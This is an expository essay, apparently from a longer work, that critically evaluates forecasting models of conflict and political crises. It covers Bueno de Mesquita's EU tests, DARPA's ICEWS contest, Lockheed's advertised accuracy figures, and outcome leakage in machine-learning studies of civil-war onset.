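The new model's mean error on the full set was 22.8 points, much lower than the old model's 30.2 but no better than the weighted mean's 22.5. Bueno de Mesquita accepted that Achen's finding held for EU decisions in general, but argued that most of them were a poor test of a theory about coercion. He had never expected his models to do well where the same governments keep meeting and trading favours.

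He therefore looked for issues that were more like a real contest. On 125 of the 162 issues, an existing EU policy would stay in force if the talks failed. He picked out the other 37, reasoning that governments would have to fight harder over a new policy if they had no agreed one to fall back on. At Thomson's suggestion, he also looked at the 111 issues that came from new laws rather than amendments.

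He also argued that the model had lacked information. The experts had not rated resolve for any of the 162 issues, so he had to give every actor a score of 50. Thomson supplied nine further issues for which experts had rated resolve. The table shows the mean errors when all actors are treated as equally influential, with the median errors in brackets.

| Method | All 162 issues | 111 new issues | 37 without a fallback | 9 with resolve |
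|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 22.8 (12.7) | 23.4 (12.9) | 16.9 (8.2) | 8.9 (7.7) |
| Weighted mean | 22.5 (14.4) | 23.8 (14.5) | 19.4 (8.6) | 11.8 (12.5) |
| Weighted median | 28.2 (20.0) | 27.9 (20.0) | 19.8 (5.0) | 29.4 (20.0) |
| Old model | 30.2 (20.5) | 31.1 (20.0) | 29.4 (10.0) | 21.5 (18.5) |

The new model beats the weighted mean in both smaller sets and does best of all on the nine issues with complete data. Bueno de Mesquita also used stepwise regression to select the forecasts that best accounted for the outcomes. This selected the weighted mean for the full set but the new model for the more competitive subsets, even after he removed the issues on which the two methods agreed. He concluded that the model's extra complexity was worthwhile in the settings he had designed it for.

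### How far the defence goes

The defence is weak for the old model, the one the CIA used. If the EU's habit of compromise had been the problem, the old model should have matched the weighted mean on the 37 more competitive issues. Its median error fell by half, but its mean error hardly changed and was still ten points higher than the weighted mean's. The old model was also less accurate than the weighted mean on the other two subsets.

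The EU results don't prove that the model failed at the CIA, where many of the questions were about coups, insurgencies and hostile governments. Bueno de Mesquita contrasts the EU results with the much better record that Feder reported, though the weighted mean might have done just as well on the CIA cases.

The new model has a stronger claim, but its advantage is small and depends on choices made after the outcomes were known. Bueno de Mesquita chose the 37 issues himself. His reason is plausible, though one could also argue that governments with no policy to fall back on have more to lose from failed talks and so more reason to compromise. Of the 37 issues, 29 are also among the 111, so the two subsets are not independent tests. On the 125 issues he set aside, the mean error works out to about 24.5 for the new model and 23.4 for the weighted mean.

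Bueno de Mesquita also treated all actors as equally influential, which he thought suited a body as cooperative as the EU. He reports that this generally produced better forecasts. With the 2006 book's measure of influence, the new model's mean error is 25.8 on the full set, against 23.7 for the weighted mean, and 28.0 against 24.7 on the new issues. On the 37 issues without a fallback, the two methods tie at 19.7.

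The ranking also depends on whether the methods are compared by median or mean error. On the full set, the new model has the lower median error, while the weighted mean has a slightly lower mean error. On the 37 issues, the weighted median has a lower median error than either. The median error describes a typical issue but doesn't show how bad the worst misses were, which might matter most to an official preparing for the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita gives both figures throughout and calls the choice between them a matter of judgement.

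The regressions seem to separate the models more clearly than the forecast errors do because stepwise regression can keep one of two very similar forecasts and drop the other. Regression also rescales each forecast to fit the known outcomes, which nobody can do before a negotiation ends.

The results on issues with complete data are the most interesting part of the defence, but there are only nine such issues. The new model's errors on them add up to about 80 points and the weighted mean's to about 106, so a single issue could account for the whole difference. These issues also seem to have been easier to forecast, since the weighted mean's average error was only about half as large as on the full set.

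Bueno de Mesquita then replaced the experts' resolve ratings on these nine issues with the default score of 50 that he had used for all the others. The new model's mean error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. He takes this as a sign of how much the missing ratings reduced the model's accuracy on the 162 issues, and he may be right. But it also means a client with poor estimates of resolve would have done better with the weighted mean.

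He does not say whether the experts rated resolve before or after the decisions, which matters because an actor who got its way looks firm in retrospect. The weighted mean did not use these ratings, so a fairer comparison would have been with an average that gave extra weight to the actors least willing to move. If that average had done as well as the new model, the new model's success would be due to the ratings rather than the game theory.

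Bueno de Mesquita mentions in a footnote that he tried a version without the uncertainty about other actors' types and found it less accurate. He doesn't say which cases he used. If they included the European issues, he chose his model partly by how well it fitted the same cases used to test it. A test on new issues, with resolve rated in advance and the program left unchanged, would have settled most of these questions. He also called for tests in more varied settings.

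### Rebuilding the old model

In 2011, Scholz and colleagues asked whether an outsider could reproduce the old model's results. They quote a New York Times article explaining that Bueno de Mesquita could not publish the program because his former firm owned it. He believed his papers contained enough mathematics for anyone to build something close to it.

The papers were not always consistent. For instance, the subscripts in the formula for an actor's willingness to take risks were reversed between 1985 and 1997, so the formula added up a different set of threats. The researchers chose the version that made more sense to them and tested their program on the car emissions dispute.

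The 1994 book included graphs of what one country expected to gain by challenging each of the others, and what each of them expected to gain by challenging it. A country's place on the graph indicates whether the two countries are heading for conflict, compromise or stalemate. The rebuilt program put every country in the same quarter of the graph as the book did for Belgium and France, but not for the Netherlands. The book's graph for the Netherlands matched the program's results for Luxembourg, and Scholz and colleagues concluded that the book contained a mistake.

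They thought the odds of such a match by chance were far below one in a million. That is too confident, because it assumes that each country's position is independent of the others', and requiring a country only to land in the right quarter of a graph is a loose standard. They had also needed to choose a probability that things stay as they are if nobody issues a challenge. The 1994 chapter gave no value, and they used 1. With one half, the value in Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 article, Greece and Belgium moved to different quarters of one graph.

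The rebuilt program gave "wildly different results" for another published example, from 1997, whichever value they used. Its forecast for the car dispute also failed to settle. Bueno de Mesquita had reported a forecast of 8.35 years, rising to a stable 9.05. The rebuilt program's forecast was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, 7.4 after the sixth, 8.8 after the seventh and 9.6 after the eighth.

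The governments agreed on 8.83 years. A user who stopped the program after seven rounds would have had a nearly perfect forecast, but stopping after six would have given one no better than the weighted mean.

Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was too early to build the model into other software. The instability may come from their reconstruction, which ran for a fixed number of rounds, whereas Bueno de Mesquita's program had its own rule for when to stop. Running the original program on the same ten countries would show whether it is also unstable.

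## ICEWS and the Arab uprisings, 2007–2015

Bueno de Mesquita already knew how the European issues had ended when he decided which ones were a fair test of his new model. DARPA tested ICEWS more strictly. It hired several teams, withheld two years of outcomes, and scored the teams' forecasts against those outcomes. Only Lockheed Martin's team passed. That was an achievement, but a forecaster could have earned most of the marks by predicting that existing rebellions would continue.

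### From news reports to a forecast

*Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) Computational Social Science Experimental Proving Ground* (O'Brien, 2008) describes the first phase of the work. Sean O'Brien managed the programme at DARPA, and his slides are marked as restricted to US government agencies. The software processed 6.5 million news stories from 75 sources, including the *Jakarta Post* and Pakistan Newswire. It used a dictionary of over 8,000 actors and another of over 15,000 verb phrases to record who had done what to whom. For example, if a newspaper reported that police had fired on strikers in Dhaka, the software would record a hostile act by the police against the strikers, with a date and a place.

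The software made many mistakes. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) reported that informal checks put its accuracy at over 70 per cent, up from 50 per cent for earlier programs. People doing the same job reach about 80 per cent at best.

The teams combined the events with facts about each country that change more slowly, such as its political institutions, its wealth and the ethnic groups shut out of power. Ward's group at Duke University, one of Lockheed's partners, built a separate statistical model for each kind of crisis. Its rebellion model used counts of how often the government and the opposition threatened, rejected or made demands of each other. In the model, the effect of this hostility depended on how many ethnic groups were excluded from power. The modellers expected rebellion to be most likely with one or two such groups, because a larger number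 would find it hard to act together.

Other partners used agent-based models, which simulate many individuals or groups that follow simple rules and influence one another. Lockheed Martin's *ICEWS Publications* lists one called VirThai, a simulated Thailand. Researchers can run such a model many times with small changes and use the share of runs that end in a rebellion as the probability of one. These models take a lot of work to build, and in the first phase one of Lockheed's two agent-based models covered only six "hard" countries and the other covered only four.

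Lockheed then merged the models' outputs, because different models did well in different countries. In the first phase it used a Bayesian network, a program that learned from past cases how far to trust each model. A later version, according to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, used a method called ensemble Bayesian model averaging. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average of the models' probabilities:

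$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability from model *k*. The weights *w<sub>k</sub>* add up to 1 and are larger for models that did well on earlier data. If three models estimate the risk of a rebellion at 20, 60 and 90 per cent and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the merged forecast is 46 per cent.

### DARPA's contest

The contest covered 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command, from Russia and China to Fiji and Madagascar. DARPA had ratings of the crises in each country from 1998 to 2006. It gave the teams the ratings for 1998–2004 and withheld those for 2005 and 2006.

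The teams forecast how intense each country's worst crisis would be, on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether five kinds of event would occur:

- rebellion, by a group that wants autonomy or independence
- insurgency, which aims to overthrow the central government
- violence between ethnic or religious groups
- domestic political crisis, meaning serious opposition that falls short of rebellion or insurgency
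- international crisis

When Lockheed Martin (2007) announced its contract, it had also mentioned major economic crises, but the contest did not include them.

DARPA set targets for accuracy, recall and precision together, and planned to make the test harder in each phase.

| Phase | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Type of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 80% | 80% | 70% | past events, 1–6 months ahead |
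| 2 | over 85% | 80% | 70% | real time, 1–3 months ahead |
| 3 | over 85% | 80% | 70% | real time, 1 month ahead |

A system that never issued a warning could not have met the recall target. The precision target looks very demanding compared with the 7 per cent that the Task Force's model achieved worldwide.

Lockheed's team met all three targets for the intensity scale and for rebellion, insurgency and ethnic or religious violence, but not for domestic political crises or international crises. It passed anyway because DARPA counted only each team's best three types of event. This rule made passing easier. If a team had an independent 50% chance of meeting the targets for each type, its chance of meeting them for at least three of the five would be 50%, compared with 12.5% for three types named in advance.

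O'Brien also shows that in Lockheed's quarterly results, the team met the targets for rebellion and insurgency but narrowly missed them for ethnic or religious violence. He reports that none of the other teams passed but does not give their scores.

Withholding the ratings kept each team from finding out which of its models did best on 2005 and 2006 and submitting that one. This prevented the second-order overfitting that weakened the Task Force's own backtest. The teams also had no say in whether the results were reported. O'Brien told other officials that all the teams but one had failed, whereas a researcher whose private backtest goes badly can try something else without telling anyone.

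However, DARPA could withhold only its ratings from the teams, not news of the events. The teams worked in 2007 and 2008, so anyone modelling Thailand knew that the army had seized power there in September 2006. A modeller might have unintentionally favoured a version of the model that made Thailand look unstable. Real-time forecasts, which DARPA planned for the second phase, would remove that problem.

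Under the scoring rule, a probability of two-thirds or more counted as a forecast that the event would happen, one-third or less as a forecast that it would not, and anything in between as "no forecast". In O'Brien's example, the probability of an international crisis involving Bangladesh fell into this middle range in four of the eight quarters. He doesn't explain how DARPA scored such quarters. If it left them out, a team could have improved its results by giving the hardest cases probabilities in the middle range.

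### Old rebellions and new ones

Contestants had to predict whether a country would have a rebellion, which is much easier than predicting whether one will start. Rebellions often last for years, so a list of the countries with one today is a good forecast of which countries will have one in six months.

Suppose that five of the 29 countries had a rebellion throughout 2005 and 2006, and that two more had one that began in January 2006 and lasted all year. Over the eight quarters, 48 of the 232 country-quarters would have a rebellion. A forecaster who copied the list of rebellions from the end of 2004 would get 40 of the 48 right and raise no false alarms, for a recall of 83 per cent, a precision of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 97 per cent. The forecaster would meet all of DARPA's targets despite missing both new rebellions.

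The real results show signs of this. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* (Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, 2012) summarises the findings of O'Brien's 2010 article about the programme. Accuracy was generally above 90 per cent, but the models correctly predicted less than 56 per cent of the onsets and endings of events within the year in which they occurred. Their forecasts of domestic political crises were "disappointingly poor".

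Predicting up to half of the changes would still be useful, since always predicting no change would miss all of them. How useful depends on how often the models predicted changes that didn't happen, which Tikuisis and colleagues do not report.

### The advertised 80 per cent

Lockheed Martin's product page *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* advertises "an aggregate forecast accuracy of more than 80 percent", but further down it gives the forecast accuracy as greater than 90 per cent. It also claims over 80 per cent accuracy for coding news reports into events, which is a different task. It cites no source for any of these figures and gives no recall or precision.

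The first figure is the same as DARPA's target for the first phase, "> 80%", so it probably began as the pass mark for Lockheed's team. The second matches the accuracy in O'Brien's 2010 article. If these are the sources, both figures are the share of all forecasts that were correct, and a large number of quiet cases inflates that share. A buyer would have learned more from the recall and precision that DARPA also required, and most of all from the figure for onsets and endings.

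The page also applies its figures to a much larger system than the one DARPA tested in 2008. The larger version of ICEWS covered 167 countries with more than 80 models. Lockheed may have tested it just as carefully, but the page does not describe any test.

### Egypt

In January 2011 protests spread from Tunisia to Egypt, and President Mubarak resigned on 11 February. The Senate Intelligence Committee asked why the US government had not foreseen this. Its chair, Dianne Feinstein, thought the CIA should have had more warning, since the demonstrators were using the internet. Woocher (2011), in *Egypt's Protests Underscore Importance of Early Warning*, noted that people disagreed about whether the government had failed to anticipate the crisis or had received warnings and not responded well.

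According to Predictive Heuristics, the blog of Ward's team, *Wired* magazine criticised the Pentagon's ICEWS forecasting project in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, at a time when the project covered only Asia.

The reply is essentially right. Ward and colleagues list the 29 countries in their 2012 paper, and none of them is in North Africa or the Middle East. The military was also trying out the system at its Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America. ICEWS therefore made no forecast about Egypt. Even if it had covered Egypt and missed the revolution, that one error would be little evidence of how accurate the system was, because it forecasts for dozens of countries every month.

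But the same reply limits what Lockheed can claim from the contest, because it means that ICEWS's results in Asia are not much evidence that it would have worked in Egypt. The Egyptian uprising began as mass opposition to the government, without an armed rebellion, so DARPA would have classed it as a domestic political crisis. Lockheed's team had missed its targets for that kind of event even in the countries it had studied.

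The other reason concerns how unrest spreads. O'Brien reports a "repulsion" effect among the "new insights" of the first phase. When one country had social unrest, countries with similar patterns of events became less likely to have it. In early 2011 the opposite seemed to happen, as protests spread from one Arab country to the next. The pattern may have been real in Asia between 1998 and 2006, or it may have been an accident of the data. Either way, a model that relied on it would have forecast a lower chance of revolution in Egypt after the one in Tunisia.

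### Paraguay

Lockheed claimed a success in Paraguay, where parliament removed the president in a sudden impeachment in June 2012. According to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, analysts had forecast three months earlier that a domestic political crisis might occur there. Mark Hoffman, a manager at Lockheed, told AFCEA's magazine that the coup had surprised many people and was an example of the all-round vision ICEWS was meant to provide.

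One correct forecast cannot confirm that the system works, any more than one miss can refute it. The article says that a crisis "might" come, but gives neither a probability nor the text of the forecast. A domestic political crisis can also mean many things besides an impeachment, including strikes and street fighting between parties. Hoffman, who chose the example, worked for the company that made the system.

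The number of forecasts matters most. The article credits ICEWS with models for 177 countries and five kinds of event. If each combination produced one forecast a month, the company had 885 a month to pick from afterwards. To judge the warning about Paraguay, an official would need to know how many other countries had a warning for a domestic political crisis that spring, and how many of those had no crisis that summer.

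Gary King, who had corrected the Task Force's probabilities a decade earlier, made a similar point about another company, Recorded Future, in WGBH's *Predicting the Future* (2012). There, the company cited a forecast about Yemen that had come true five months late, and admitted that it had not predicted the Arab Spring. King called the Yemen forecast a start, but he wanted to know whether the company had been right because of its method or by chance, which one prediction picked out of a hundred could not show.

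ICEWS was not the only system said to have forecast the impeachment in Paraguay. Goodman, in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, credits EMBERS with forecasting it too. EMBERS came out of a forecasting programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Both systems may have picked up real signs of trouble in Paraguay, but EMBERS was sending out 45 to 50 alerts a day when Goodman wrote, so there were even more forecasts to choose from.

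### The new wars of 2011

In their 2013 article, Ward and colleagues published much fuller results for a worldwide model of armed conflict called CRISP. This was their own contribution to the larger system, not Lockheed's merged forecast. They fitted it to monthly data from 1997 onwards and kept a later period, ending in December 2011, for testing. That period included the wars that followed the Arab uprisings.

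The model seemed to do almost as well on the later months as on the earlier ones. Accuracy fell from 97 to 94 per cent and precision from 88 to 86 per cent, though recall fell further, from 84 to 70 per cent. Never issuing a warning would have been 86 per cent accurate on the test months, so the model's 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. But a recall of 70 per cent with so few false alarms is far better than anything the Task Force achieved.

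The model mostly recognised wars that had already started. The test period had 286 country-months of conflict, but only four conflicts began during it, in Senegal, Nigeria, Syria and Libya. Given their starting dates, these four can account for at most 24 of the 286. The last column of the table shows whether each new conflict's probability in the month it began was high enough to count as a warning.

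| Cut-off | Conflict months caught | False alarms | New conflicts above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 199 of 286 | 33 | none |
| 30% | 232 of 286 | 61 | none |
| 10% | 245 of 286 | 117 | Senegal, Nigeria |
| 5% | 261 of 286 | 163 | Senegal, Nigeria |

No sensible cut-off would have flagged the other two, Libya and Syria. The model put the probability of conflict at 0.044 per cent in Libya and 0.037 per cent in Syria, both less than one in 2,000. Its estimate for Libya was the same in the month after the war began.

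This is probably because the model gave every country its own constant, estimated from that country's past. A country that had been peaceful since 1997 would get a very low constant, and even a month of alarming news could not raise its predicted risk by much. A country with a long war would get a high one. Such a model is very good at identifying countries already at war but slow to detect a new war.

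An obvious comparison is with a rule that predicts every country will stay as it was when the test began. If all the other conflicts were already under way by then, this rule would have correctly predicted at least 262 of the 286 conflict months, or 92 per cent, though it would also have given a false alarm for every month after a war ended. Ward and colleagues decided against such a comparison, explaining in a footnote that a model based only on past conflict cannot count as a theory of why rare wars begin. That is reasonable for testing theories, but an official choosing a forecasting tool would want to know whether it is more accurate than a list of the countries that were in conflict the month before.

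The team acknowledged this weakness in its article. It listed the four low probabilities in a separate table, conceded that the model missed the violence in Libya, and argued that one benefit of forecasting is "that we actually know what we got wrong". But it is easy to confuse a war with the start of a war, and the team did so in its blog post about the article, where it wrote that the model correctly predicted 199 of 286 "conflict onsets".

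### A test without the continuing crises

Peter Tikuisis, of Canada's defence research organisation, and David Carment and Yiagadeesen Samy, of Carleton University, built a smaller model similar to ICEWS but unconnected with it. The model covered 25 countries, each for two two-year periods between 1990 and 2005, and forecast whether a crisis would occur in the next half-month.

Six trained people read 26,277 news events and scored each one from −9 (most destabilising) to +9 (most stabilising). An event got −9 if it directly threatened the state, affected most of the country's political groups, and was worse than anything in the previous five years. The researchers counted a half-month with such an event as a crisis. If one crisis directly followed another, they dropped the later one from the analysis, so the model got no credit for predicting that a crisis would continue.

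They fitted the model to 21 of the countries, where there were 38 crises in 1,711 half-months. It issued two warnings, one of them correct, and was 98 per cent accurate. When they applied it to the remaining four countries, it issued no warnings and so missed all nine crises, yet it was at least 94 per cent accurate in each country.

They also fitted a separate model to each of four unstable countries, using three years of data, and tested it on the fourth.

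| Country and test year | Crises | Warnings | Correct warnings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau, 2004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Sri Lanka, 1997 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 87% |
| Sudan, 1997 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Yemen, 1999 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 64% |

Tikuisis and colleagues concluded that the model's precision and recall were not high or consistent enough for practical use. Recall was low partly because they had deliberately set the cut-off high, as they thought users would trust a system that gave few warnings but was usually right. They report that other ways of choosing the cut-off led to the same conclusion. They suspected that the weeks before a crisis vary too much, with tensions rising steadily before some crises and a period of calm before others.

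Their results don't show that ICEWS failed. Predicting the right half-month is much harder than predicting something within six months, and they had only about 22 events per country a month, whereas ICEWS had millions of news stories. But their finding that computer-coded events gave no useful warning of crises should have worried ICEWS's builders. The data were also incomplete for nine of the 25 countries. News agencies report little from places such as Gabon or Guinea-Bissau until something dramatic happens there, and better coding software cannot make up for missing reports.

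### After DARPA

ICEWS continued despite the criticism, and by about 2015 it had gone from a research project to an established programme, which the Pentagon calls a programme of record. Hoffman told AFCEA that the team had met DARPA's targets, but he did not give the scores. He also said that various parts of the government were using the system. By then it drew on 6,000 news sources and could add a story to its database within 10 to 15 minutes.

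The first part of ICEWS to enter regular military use seems to have been iTRACE, which tracks current events in the news and does not forecast. Lockheed Martin lists a 2012 paper on bringing iTRACE into a planning network at US Strategic Command. An analyst can use it to see that clashes in a province have doubled since last month, and can open the original stories to check. iTRACE can be useful even if nobody can predict a revolution, but its value depends on how well the software codes the news.

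Lockheed also put ICEWS data on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so researchers with no connection to the Pentagon could use the coded events to build and test their own models. To check the advertised accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent, they would also need the system's past forecasts and the dates it made them. Neither Lockheed's product page nor AFCEA's article mentions releasing those.

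## Re-tests on later years and the discovery of leakage, 2016–2023

Outsiders could not re-test ICEWS, but they had the data and program for the Task Force's model, so they could later test it on events that happened after it was built. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that it did relatively poorly on those events and that its predictive power had varied a good deal from one period to another. It performed best in 1995–2004, the same ten years on which the Task Force had tested it and correctly predicted 18 of 21 onsets.

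### Why the best years were the test years

Bowlsby and colleagues report that the decline was not simply due to the Arab uprisings. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any type of regime, and several long-lived autocracies broke down in 2011. The researchers conclude that the causes of instability change over time, so a model that fits one period may not fit the next.

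They found similar problems in two other models, one of armed conflict and one of nonviolent uprisings. The second was partly Chenoweth's own work, which makes the criticism more credible.

Chance may also explain some of the fall, because onsets are so rare. Suppose the model's true recall was 75 per cent in every decade, and every decade had 21 onsets. It would catch at least 18 (86 per cent) about one time in five, and at most 14 (67 per cent) about one time in four. Recall could therefore fall from 86 to 67 per cent without any change in the world.

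Overfitting and hindsight could also have contributed, because the Task Force chose its variables using data up to 2003, and researchers have had less time to revise their ratings of recent years in light of later events. Both would make the model look less accurate after 2004, but neither explains why it did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, which were also in the Task Force's data. The remaining explanations are luck and real change. The other two models also had trouble, which favours real change, though the same unlucky run of events may have affected all three.

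The Task Force could have discovered the problem before it published anything. Its data went back to 1955, so it could have run the same worldwide test on 1975–84 and 1985–94 and given officials the range of results. After publication, someone could have rescored the model every year as new onsets came in, and would probably have seen a decline within a few years.

### How outcomes get into a model

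A backtest can also fail because information about the test cases reached the model while researchers were building it. This is called leakage, and it usually happens by accident, when outcomes get into the training data during a routine step such as filling in missing values.

Data on poor countries have many gaps, and most statistical programs cannot use a row with a missing value, so researchers fill the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the rest of the data. Suppose farm exports make up about 10 per cent of the economy in countries at peace and 20 per cent in countries where a civil war is starting, and the figure for one test country is missing. If the data used for imputation show that this country had a war, the program will fill in something close to 20. The forecasting model then correctly predicts a war, but it does so from a figure that was close to 20 only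 because the war had happened.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, measured the effect with simulated data. They created 2,000 cases, half of them with a war, and a single variable that tended to be somewhat higher in the war cases. The best possible rule would classify only about 69 per cent of such cases correctly. They then deleted some of the values and filled in the gaps using the training and test cases together. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared, although deleting data should make forecasting harder.

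Choosing a model's settings can leak outcomes too. Many researchers use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been scored. They may also use these scores to pick the best of several settings. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true AUC of 0.80, but chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 0.03. The best of the 20 will then score about 0.86 through chance alone, which is another case of second-order overfitting.

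Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, showed that faulty testing can make a model appear to predict events from pure noise. They generated 2,000 cases, 5 per cent of them events, and 90 variables unrelated to the events, so a sound test should find no predictive skill. They found almost none when they set the test cases aside first. But the model seemed able to predict events when they discarded most of the non-events before dividing the data, so that the test parts contained as many events as non-events. It also scored impressively on the cases used to build it.

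### The claim for random forests

These errors mattered because political scientists were turning to machine learning, hoping for better forecasts. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues claimed a large improvement. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a country's income is below a certain level. A random forest grows many such trees on random portions of the data and combines their answers. Like King and Zeng's neural networks, it can find complicated patterns that a simple logistic regression misses.

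Their forest had a cross-validated AUC of 0.91 for civil war onsets, while three well-known logistic regressions scored between 0.77 and 0.82. They also reported that, on new data, the forest predicted 9 of 20 onsets and the logistic regressions none. Other researchers soon cited the article as evidence of what machine learning could do.

The journal published two critiques on the last day of 2018. One was a comment by Wang (2018) with the same title as the original article, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*. Wang noticed that the area under the random forest's curve in one of the article's graphs was visibly larger than the 0.91 it should have been. The area was 0.97, because Muchlinski and colleagues had drawn the curve for a model fitted to all the data, including the cases it was supposed to predict. With cross-validation,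 the forest missed many of the wars it had seemed to predict.

The test on new data was invalid because, as both critiques found, the code never applied the forest to the new cases. According to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, it instead drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's predictions for the old data and assigned them to the new country-years.

Random draws from the forest's predictions could identify nine wars out of twenty because the predicted probabilities were so high. Wang found that they averaged 33.6 per cent, in data where only 1.6 per cent of the cases were onsets, so a random draw would often look like a warning. The logistic regressions gave lower probabilities, and draws from their predictions did not often look like warnings. The comparison therefore showed which model gave higher probabilities overall but did not measure which was better at forecasting.

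Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then tested the forest properly by fitting it to data up to 1989 and scoring it on 1990–2000. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is stricter than the ordinary AUC because false alarms lower it more. A random ranking scores about the base rate. The forest scored 0.43 on the cases used to build it and 0.07 on the later years. Wang calculated that the cross-validated forest, which had an ordinary AUC of 0.91, scored only 0.14 on this measure, so most of its warnings would have been false.

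### The error that the critics missed

Muchlinski and colleagues answered both critiques in *Seeing the forest through the trees* (2019) and released revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton later found another error in both the revised and the original code. The program filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and used the outcomes to do so.

The 2016 article did not mention that over 95 per cent of the values in the new test data were missing. Of the 90 variables, 70 had no values at all. Nearly all the data the forest used for these countries therefore came from the imputation program, which had been given the record of where wars had occurred.

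The imputed values also gave the forest an advantage over its rivals. In the original data, agricultural exports in war cases and peace cases overlapped a great deal, but the imputed values for peace cases fell within a narrow range, clearly apart from those for war cases. A forest can classify values inside a narrow range as peace, whereas a logistic regression has a single weight for each variable and can only treat higher values as riskier or as safer.

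Two other articles, Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang's comment, reused the file of imputed data. Wang had corrected the graph and then reported an even better result with AdaBoost, a method that builds trees one after another. Kapoor and Narayanan repeated all three analyses with and without the leakage. The table gives the AUC of each article's main model and of whichever older logistic regression did best after the correction.

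| Article | Main model, with leakage | Main model, corrected | Logistic regression, with leakage | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The first row is weak evidence about random forests, since no method can forecast from data that are almost entirely missing. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against treating such a data set as a good test. The second row, which covers the years after 1988 and has 19 per cent of the values missing, is more informative. On those data, the logistic regression that Fearon and Laitin published in 2003 did slightly better than a random forest from 2017.

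Some leakage may remain in the last two rows. Kapoor and Narayanan filled in missing values separately for the training and test data, but the program they used requires the outcome of every case as input, so the wars in the test data could still have influenced the values filled in there. If so, the corrected scores for the newer models are probably still too high, which would strengthen the conclusion that these models were no better.

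Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers from 2016 to 2021. Twelve tested a forecast of civil war on separate data and shared complete data and code. The four that had errors were the same four that claimed complex methods were clearly better than logistic regression. One of them, by Kaufman and colleagues, reported near-perfect accuracy because it included variables that stood in for the outcome, much as a doctor could "predict" high blood pressure from a prescription for blood pressure pills.

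Three of the four errors go back to one group's imputed data, so there were only two independent mistakes. The re-analysis removes the published evidence that machine learning had improved forecasts of civil war, but it doesn't prove that machine learning can't improve them. A modest improvement would be hard to detect with so few wars to test on. One of the other papers used a test set with only 11 onsets. It reported an AUC of 0.85, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the twelve papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

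Their definition of leakage covers two of the Task Force's problems. One is using the test data to help choose variables. The other is leaving out the hardest cases, as a study of autism did when it excluded borderline patients.

### Catching leakage earlier

A careful reader could have spotted the error in the graph when the article appeared in 2016. But the random draws were visible only in the code, and Neunhoeffer and Sternberg noticed them by comparing the code with the article. Journal reviewers rarely have time to do this and often do not receive the code.

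The imputation error lasted longest, although a fairly simple check would probably have exposed it. Researchers can shuffle the outcomes at random, so that no variable can predict them, and then repeat the whole procedure from imputation to scoring. The AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, outcomes are leaking into the model. The check takes little more than computer time, and Muchlinski and colleagues could have run it before submitting the article.

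Kapoor and Narayanan propose that every such article come with a form they call a model info sheet. Researchers would have to explain why no step in building the model used the test data, why each variable was legitimate, and why the test cases represent the ones the article makes claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan believe the form would have revealed the leakage in all four papers. It might have, but researchers who don't realise that imputation can leak outcomes may sincerely write that they kept the test data separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that answers could be false and that someone would still need the code to check them.

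A more reliable protection is to withhold the outcomes from the modellers, as DARPA did with its ratings for 2005 and 2006. If the modellers do not have the list of wars, their imputation program cannot use it to fill in missing data. Live forecasts also avoid the problem, because the outcomes have not happened yet and so cannot be in the data or in the text used to train a language model.

### Fifteen countries at risk of genocide

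In August 2012, the Atrocity Forecasting Project, a group of researchers in Australia, published a list of the 15 countries most at risk of a new genocide or politicide in 2011–2015, according to its model. The model ranked 142 countries using data up to 2010. Goldsmith and Butcher, who were members of the group, later scored the list in *Genocide Forecasting*.

The Task Force's data were slow to arrive and contained only two onsets, so the researchers added two other measures. One was whether the UN's special advisers on genocide had issued a warning about the country. The other was whether Genocide Watch, a campaigning organisation, had raised the country to the "extermination" stage on its scale.

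| | UN warnings | Genocide Watch | Task Force data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the list | 4 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 2 |
| True-positive rate (recall) | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| True-negative rate | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Precision | 27% | 27% | 7% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The true-negative rates depend mostly on the length of the list, as in the Task Force's own worldwide test. On the Task Force's data, the rate would have been 89 per cent even if the list had missed both onsets.

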